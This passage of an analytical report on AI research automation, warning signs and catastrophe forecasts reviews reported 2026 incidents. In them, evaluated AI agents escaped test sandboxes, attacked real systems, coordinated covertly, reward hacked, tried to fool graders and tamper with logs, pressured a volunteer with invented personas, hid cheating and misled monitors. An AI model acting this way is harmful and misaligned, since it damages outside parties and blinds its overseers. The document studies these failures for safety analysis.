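Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The larger uncertainty is whether AI progress needs this sort of research at all. Two of the study's authors discuss this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They think agents that improve things a computer can score will speed up some work but won't cause explosive progress, because the slowest part of research sets the overall pace. They acknowledge that they are known for this position and that it could influence their study.

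P-Zero Research seems to have published the evaluation of research taste that Halstead cited in August as a preliminary result, and AI does much better in the published version. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a research problem and lets it choose experiments, while a separate AI does the coding. The score depends on how much computing power the model needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

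By Sherburn's measurements, efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, but the quality of the final results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. More data should show which trend to believe. Six months after Opus 5.5, the best model should be about nine times as efficient as the experts if the three-month doubling continues, and about three times as efficient if the 14-month doubling returns.

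TasteVal supplies the research problem, and other tests suggest that choosing one is harder for AI:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from research available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but were far behind on specific approaches.
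- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The tests by Baig and Zhong score a model by how closely it agrees with people, so a model with better judgement than people would do badly on them.

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. These are the group's own opinions, but repeating the ratings would show whether automation is spreading to the whole job or only increasing in coding.

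### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study that asked forecasters how various results would change their forecasts. Eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters took part. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning a two-year period with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had passed a given test.

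| Assumption | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The result on month-long projects would close most of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecast from 8% to 18%. That multiplies their odds by about 2.5, so they think the result is roughly 2.5 times as likely if the acceleration happens than if it doesn't. This is approximate because the figures are medians. The experts would change their forecast little, apparently because they already expected something like this result.

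Both the AI experts and the superforecasters thought they would learn little from seeing AI beat humans at RE-Bench's day-long tasks. Many of them already expected this to happen by 2027. One participant also doubted that the benchmark captured the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts would consider acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still doubt it.

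With only 18 participants, one or two people could change these medians a lot. The forecasts are also old, and METR's November estimate makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, although a doubling at one company is well short of a threefold acceleration that would have to last through 2027 and 2028.

The study's experts and superforecasters also estimated the probability of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. So even if people agreed about when AI research will speed up, they would still disagree widely about what happens next.

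For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about AI risk. It arranged their responses into branching questions, such as how likely one event is by 2050 if another happens by 2030. Superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions about 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

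*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much after weeks of discussion. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

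The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave severe harm from AI a 30% chance, and the worried group gave it 40%. A good part of their dispute was therefore about lead time. Few events before 2030 can settle what will happen by 2100.

### What to watch for

The table lists observations that would change estimates of when AI will automate AI research, with the most informative near the top. Success at open-ended research comes first because the superforecasters in METR's pilot said it would change their forecasts, and today's models still fail at it. Further failures would move the estimates later only gradually, since many people expect them. The thresholds and waiting times are rough judgements.

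| Observation | Shortens the estimate if | Lengthens the estimate if | Who can make it | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' papers on unpublished research questions | The original authors accept several | New models keep failing in the same ways | Kirgis and colleagues, who plan a larger set of papers | Within months |
| Inventing a training method | An agent matches most of the human gain without having seen the method | Gains stay near 15% | Owen and Bye at Epoch AI | Within months, using a method too new for the models to know |
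| Uplift among a leading company's own engineers, on fixed tasks | It is 4 or more | It is below about 1.5 | An AI company, ideally with METR | Weeks, once a company agrees |
| Pace of progress inside AI companies | It passes three times the old pace, or doubles at a second company too | It falls back, or extra chips for experiments explain most of it | METR, if companies give it access | About three months per company |
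| Efficiency at choosing experiments | The best model is about nine times as efficient as experts | It is about three times as efficient | Sherburn | Spring 2027 |
| Choosing research questions | Models' proposals come close to what researchers go on to publish | The gap stays as wide as it is now | Zhong and colleagues | Early 2028, after another year of publications |

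## How much warning recent AI failures gave and how it was used

A short lead time would matter less if AI problems came with clear warning. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and developers fix the cause each time, people don't have to solve everything beforehand. Several researchers whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019 gave this as a reason for optimism, and some forecasters of AI catastrophe also expect early accidents to prompt better protection. The events of 2026 are a good test of this idea.

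### What the optimists expected

Rohin Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. In the Alignment Newsletter, where he summarised four of the interviews, he argued that researchers will see problems in advance and solve them because nobody wants to build misaligned AI. His biggest disagreement with the pessimists was that he thought gradual progress much more likely than a sudden jump. He suspected they also disagreed about whether developers would fix problems properly or apply patches that stop working on more capable systems.

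Adam Gleave also expected researchers to solve the problems eventually. But he told Bergal's team that researchers paid too little attention to reliability, and that this probably wouldn't change until they faced strong outside or commercial pressure. Robin Hanson thought most of the work should wait until the problem was clearer.

The interviewees also described what would change their minds. Shah wanted to know how people had handled earlier technologies and how AI researchers deal with problems now. Paul Christiano wanted to see how well the relevant institutions solve similar problems. He would also learn something if an AI made a small-scale "treacherous turn", behaving well until it could get away with behaving badly. Gleave would worry more if developers were in an arms race, and less if AI researchers took up safety problems unprompted.

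### What happened during the tests

Testers measure how well an AI can hack by asking it to break into a practice system, often with the public version's safeguards switched off. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all went beyond their practice systems and entered real ones.

In the largest case, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the message board they used and about 700 in the attack. The agents could already produce the test's answers without solving it properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly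 to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past, so the attack gained them nothing.

Anthropic found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. According to the testers' instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Google's case was milder. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May and stopped once it determined they were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

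The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, covers 122 test runs in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

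These failures were serious but fell far short of a catastrophe, so the first half of Shah's prediction has held up so far.

### How long the warnings had been there

OpenAI traces the behaviour back to "reward hacking", in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Its example is a decade-old game-playing agent that circled a boat-racing course collecting points and never finished the race. There were also earlier incidents with hacking agents. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani of the security company Horizon3.ai says that one of his team's prototypes got out of a home network in 2019. Another security firm, Xbow, forgot to switch on its agent's guardrails during a lab test around the end of 2025, and the agent broke into a system and stole credentials (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)).

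Warnings like these showed what could go wrong, but not when it would become dangerous. METR gave a more specific warning after assessing AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet make such a deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

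METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every one.

OpenAI used such monitoring on much of its internal work, but not on the evaluations that went wrong. It also received several warnings of its own. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

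| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff could see | What they did | Time before the break-in on 11 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July problem didn't know how significant it was | About six weeks |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | Two weeks |
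| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a server and caused an outage | Security staff closed a known route, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests | Six days |

The last row is close to the pattern the pessimists predicted. OpenAI fixed the fault it could see and resumed testing. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

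AISI had less excuse for being surprised. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the attack, and AISI published a study of cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that was given an accidentally impossible task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system. Four days later, agents in a different AISI test began acting against real people. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. However, it stopped every run within an hour of its security team noticing unusual traffic.

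An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering records for METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. If someone had noticed the break-in in January, every developer could have checked its test environments before the summer.

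Developers now have less time to look for such warnings before they release a model. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a new model and now sometimes get five days.

### What developers changed

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which urged other developers to search theirs. Google didn't confirm its May incident until 18 September.

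OpenAI made expensive changes. It paused part of its training, delayed its Astra model (since released) and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. If staff get a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

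Those measures mostly restrict bad behaviour. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. During one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, and some earned rewards for it. The company is now also trying to change how models behave by training them to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

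Anthropic had begun this kind of repair before any of its incidents came to light. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is some evidence against Gleave's worry, because the company gave up time and product features without a public scandal forcing it to. But in this work it largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that is where the incidents happened.

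Anthropic also tested whether it had found a cause by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had released, did nothing as severe. Faulty training environments can therefore produce this sort of behaviour, and removing them is a real fix. AISI's results fit that explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, but AISI found no link between cheating and ability across developers, and it thinks training methods matter a great deal.

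The problem is only partly fixed. Anthropic simulated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways roughly 30% of the time. That is a large improvement in a few months, but 30% would be intolerable in a system with real power. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real case.

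Anthropic's diagnosis changed as well. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept stating that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude was explaining away strong evidence that it wasn't in one, and classed the behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic had seen milder forms in earlier models, but its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this severe. It still hasn't found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Google says its case was not misalignment. That may be right, since Gemini stopped, but Anthropic revised its own first judgement after looking more closely.

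On balance, the events of 2026 support Shah's claim that developers will try to fix causes and not only symptoms, but they give less support to the idea that developers will do so at the first warning. Developers acted on a large scale after outsiders had been harmed, and even Anthropic's earlier effort missed the area where the next failure occurred.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic deliberately created a warning in April, before the summer's accidental ones. It considered Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the members of this programme, Project Glasswing.

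Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders' exclusive head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Defenders kept part of their advantage after that because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

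Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. By November, Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. That is an average of 31 fixes a month over the seven months since April, and at that pace the rest would take 13 years.

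The pace should rise, and the count probably overstates the problem. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the list. VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of all recorded flaws. If that share applied here, they would exploit about 70 of the 4,866, although nobody can tell in advance which 70. Large companies can also fix flaws much faster than the list suggests. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year.

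Much of the world's software depends on volunteers, and early warning does little to help a volunteer who receives more reports than they can read. Two extra months of warning would probably have helped less than paying more people to write fixes.

### A fast repair and a slow one

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. In October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and news of the flaws leaked early. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass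 exploitation.

A few days of warning were enough because one group could write the fix and website owners only had to install it. Owners who weren't ready could take their sites offline for a while. Luck may also have helped, and five days is early to declare success.

Cryptography has had decades of warning. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. By then the White House had set 2035 as a target for most of the switch. Companies and governments have to find and replace the old methods in a vast number of devices and programs, many of which nobody maintains. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a large quantum computer exists, so it is already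 too late to protect some secrets.

AI is now making that lead time less certain. US officials urged a faster switch at the start of December 2026 because of unpublished discoveries about current cryptography, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

A problem found early can still be very easy to deal with. In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature method that experts had studied for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and nothing had to be replaced because nobody was using it yet.

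PHP was fixed first, even though its developers had days of warning and the cryptographers had decades. The value of a year of warning seems to depend heavily on how many people have to act and whether they already know what to do.

### How soon everyone has the same capability

For deliberate attacks, the most important deadline is the end of Toner's "adaptation buffer", when a dangerous capability becomes widely available. A developer's safeguards don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

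If open-weight models trail by the four months that Epoch AI reports, one would have matched April's Mythos Preview around August. But Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so matching it could take longer. If ordinary closed models needed seven months to catch up and open-weight models another four, an open-weight model would match it in about March 2027. Under these two scenarios, open-weight models would gain this capability four to 11 months after Mythos Preview.

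This range is rough because Epoch AI's four-month figure is for general ability rather than hacking specifically. AISI and its American counterpart tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported in July that it trailed the leading American closed models. That suggests the lag is not at the short end of the range, but they didn't give it in months. OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking ability of its July agents "soon".

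Even 11 months would be plenty of time for a problem like PHP's, but too little to fix most of the flaws on Anthropic's list at the current pace, and far too little to replace the world's encryption.

### Failures that AI systems can hide

The summer's incidents give some reason to doubt that an AI system which fails will usually do so where people can see it. The argument that small failures come first assumes that it will, because it treats an AI failure like a flaw in PHP, which doesn't behave differently when someone is looking for it.

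None of the 44 agent cases that METR collected involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence. OpenAI's agents went further in July. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they spent days trying to trick the program that graded them, including by trying to tamper with logs. People caught them anyway. This wasn't the treacherous turn that Christiano described, since the agents weren't biding their time, but people rely on the same kind of logs to investigate incidents.

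Claude didn't try to conceal anything in Anthropic's four cases, but a monitor could still have missed the worst of them. Anthropic ran a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat the incident as if nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

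Asking the model is no more reliable. In AISI's study, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Concealment would also make good news harder to interpret. Suppose it is equally likely that developers have fixed the problem and that models have merely become better at hiding it. The chance of a year without a known incident might be 80% in the first case and 60% in the second. By the rule in the previous section, such a year would raise the probability of a fix only from 50% to 57%.

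Repairs can make concealment more likely. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Anthropic therefore tries hard to avoid training on models' reasoning, and it adapted its new monitor for use in training in a way meant to avoid rewarding models for evading it. Before the freeze in April, it found that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

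## Forecasts of catastrophe under fast and slow progress

The closest thing we have to evidence about how much safer the world would be if advanced AI came ten years later is a handful of conditional forecasts. In these, people estimate the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives early or progresses fast, and again if it arrives late or progresses slowly. We can't infer the difference from the incidents of 2026, and no experiment can measure it because AGI will arrive only once.

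### Adding up the risk

To combine dates with dangers, a forecaster can divide the future into periods and use this sum:

total risk = sum over all periods of (chance that AGI arrives in the period × risk if it arrives then)

The chances of arrival describe how long the lead time is. The risks describe how much its length matters.

Eli Lifland filled in both in 2022. He had noticed that surveys asked about AI risk and about AGI dates, but as far as he knew, none had asked how the risk depends on the date. He posted the question on two online forums and gave his own answer:

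| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does | Contribution to total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Lifland gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030 and has since moved his dates much earlier. But the table still shows that the total risk depends only weakly on timing. If all the probability moved into the row for 2025 to 2030, the total would rise only to 60%. Given these risk estimates, an error of decades in the arrival date could change the total by less than ten percentage points.

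The table also implies how much each year of delay lowers the risk. The risk falls by five points over the seven and a half years from the middle of the 2025–2030 period to the middle of the 2030s, or about 0.7 points a year. The next five-point fall takes 15 years, or about 0.3 points a year.

Lifland reached his numbers by imagining how things might go well. He gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be easy enough for ordinary precautions to work, in which case the arrival date hardly matters. He gave 20% to success through hard technical work without much help from governments. Extra years would probably help there because more people could join the field, though they might not have powerful systems to study during those years. He gave the last 20% to technical work combined with a coordinated slowdown. He guessed that a later date would help slightly in that case, because it would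 probably come with more warning shots, but he wasn't sure, since developers who don't care about alignment might be leading by then.

### How others answered

Several people cited earlier in this report also answered Lifland's question, including Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey. Quintin Pope gave some of the lowest risk estimates.

| Forecaster | Risk if AGI arrives 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Average fall per year, late 2020s to 2050 |
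| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 1.8 points |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 1.0 points |
| Thomas Kwa | 63% | 53% | 43% | 25% | 0.9 points |
| Eli Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 0.4 points |
| Katja Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% | 0.2 points |
| Quintin Pope | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 0.1 points |

Kokotajlo thought a year of delay was worth about 20 times as much as Pope did. Combining Kokotajlo's risk estimates with Lifland's arrival dates gives a total risk of catastrophe of about 61%, which rises to 90% if AGI is certain to arrive between 2025 and 2030. The increase is 29 percentage points, compared with ten using Lifland's own risk estimates.

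The forecasters differed less on the proportional drop in risk. If advanced AI arrives around 2050 instead of in the late 2020s, the estimated risk falls by a sixth for Lifland, by about a third for Kwa, Grace and Pope, and by a little under half for Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

Nearly everyone who answered gave lower risks for later dates. A user called sbowman, one of the exceptions, put the risk at 15% if AGI arrives in the 2030s and 45% if it arrives after 2060. The poll was also informal and didn't define AGI, and people who read forums about AI risk are more worried than most.

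### LEAP's slow and rapid worlds

LEAP, the monthly expert panel, has produced a larger and more recent set of conditional forecasts. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave one set of probabilities assuming slow AI progress up to the end of 2030, and another assuming rapid progress.

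These scenarios are from the panel's first wave. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that they describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional could in 2025.

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, but people still make almost all real scientific breakthroughs. Household robots can make coffee, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.
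- **Rapid.** AI matches or beats the best people at most mental and physical work. It invents important new technologies, and no freelance programmer can outperform it. AI agents can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

These were the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
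| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to become that deadly. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The panel did expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, so the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 31% by then. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and mistakes that AI introduces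 into critical infrastructure.

Panelists also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. Under fast progress, the median expert estimated a 15% risk by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. The AI risk in that scenario is 2%, so the total must be near 7%. That leaves about five percentage points for other causes in both scenarios. This rough calculation suggests that the experts expect fast progress to increase the danger from AI without much changing the other risks.

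The experts expected the speed of AI progress to make less difference to some other harms. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about 50% more. The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave at least four of the ten largest economies authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. Without assuming any scenario, they expected the number to stay about the same.

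The panel wasn't confident that governments would act in time. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

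### Later AI or weaker AI

LEAP's slow world has much weaker AI in 2030 than its rapid world, and weaker AI is less able to kill people. The fivefold gap between the 2030 figures is therefore almost no evidence about whether the same AI would be safer if it came later.

The figures for 2100 are more useful. If the slow world were simply 20 years behind the rapid one, its risk by 2100 would equal the rapid world's risk by 2080. That would be about 8%, since the rapid world's risk is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The median expert put the slow world's risk by 2100 at 2%, which is lower than the 5% it would have reached even if it were 50 years behind.

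The experts therefore expected the danger to be lower if progress was slow, not just to arrive later. They may think that if AI is disappointing in 2030, it will remain so for most of the century, or that people will use the extra time to make powerful AI much safer. Their comments about time to adapt favour the second explanation, but their forecasts are consistent with both. Some panelists may also have thought hard about 2030 and very little about later years.

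Each forecaster also has to decide how long a delay the scenarios imply. One forecaster, commenting on a survey that used the same scenarios, expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. He saw a difference of only a couple of years, but it could be half a century to someone who thinks slow progress means that current methods have failed. We can't turn the gap between the forecasts into percentage points per year without knowing how long a delay the experts had in mind.

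*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey he was discussing, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and also asked how likely each scenario was. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. These weights can be used in the sum at the start of this section to estimate the total risk of the catastrophe in LEAP's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no risk for the moderate scenario, but it presumably lies between the other two, which would put the total risk by 2100 between 3.1% and 6.9%. This is only a rough guide because it combines forecasts from two groups of people and mixes averages with medians.

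Karger and colleagues also checked that each person's conditional forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast, and asked people to revise those that weren't. They found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. If the same is true of catastrophes, that would fit METR's pilot study, where assuming faster progress didn't close the gap between forecasters.

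### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event, surveyed people due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' median date, even though this definition includes physical jobs and LEAP's leaves them out.

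The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

People who expected AGI later tended to give lower risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If dates and risk estimates were unrelated, a sample of 59 people would still show a correlation at least this strong about one time in 18.

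Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because it compares different people. Lifland asked each person how the risk would change with the date, while the summit survey asked each person for only one date and one risk. A respondent who expects AGI in 2029 and gives a 60% risk may think the risk would still be 60% if AGI came in 2045. Some people may also be gloomier in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people who gave higher risks from AI also tended to give higher risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

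Critics objected to the guest list. One argued that the organisers chose guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, showed them essays by prominent members of the same circle and then polled them. He guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted that the guests shared a focus on existential risk, but said their views differed widely and thought many had answered before reading the essays. titotal added that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

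These criticisms are a good reason not to treat 2033 or 25% as what experts in general believe. Selection could also have weakened the correlation. If people who expect AGI late join the field only when they think it is very dangerous, the sample will be missing people who expect it late and are less worried. Including them would have made the link between later dates and lower risk look stronger.

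### How much the estimates differ

LEAP's experts and most of Lifland's respondents associate later or slower AI with less risk, and the summit survey shows a weak association in the same direction. Estimates of how much less risk differ enormously across the three.

| Source | Fast or early | Slow or late | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, risk by 2100 | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 5 |
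| Lifland, 2025–2030 against after 2060 | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo, the same periods | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 1.8 |
| Grace, the same periods | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 3 |

The LEAP experts' forecasts have the largest ratio between the risks under fast and slow progress and, along with Grace's, the smallest difference. The difference matters more in deciding how much a delay is worth. If delay caused these reductions, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points on the LEAP experts' figures and by 15 on Lifland's. A pessimist can therefore have more reason to want a delay than an optimist does, even if the pessimist expects it to cut the risk by a smaller proportion.

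The rows also describe different events. An existential catastrophe could leave people permanently without control of their future but kill no one, while a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and the rest could still recover. A looser definition gives much higher numbers. *New paper: Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) summarises a Delphi study, a type of survey that usually runs over several rounds, with 272 participants. Its experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. In that study, a catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, whereas LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

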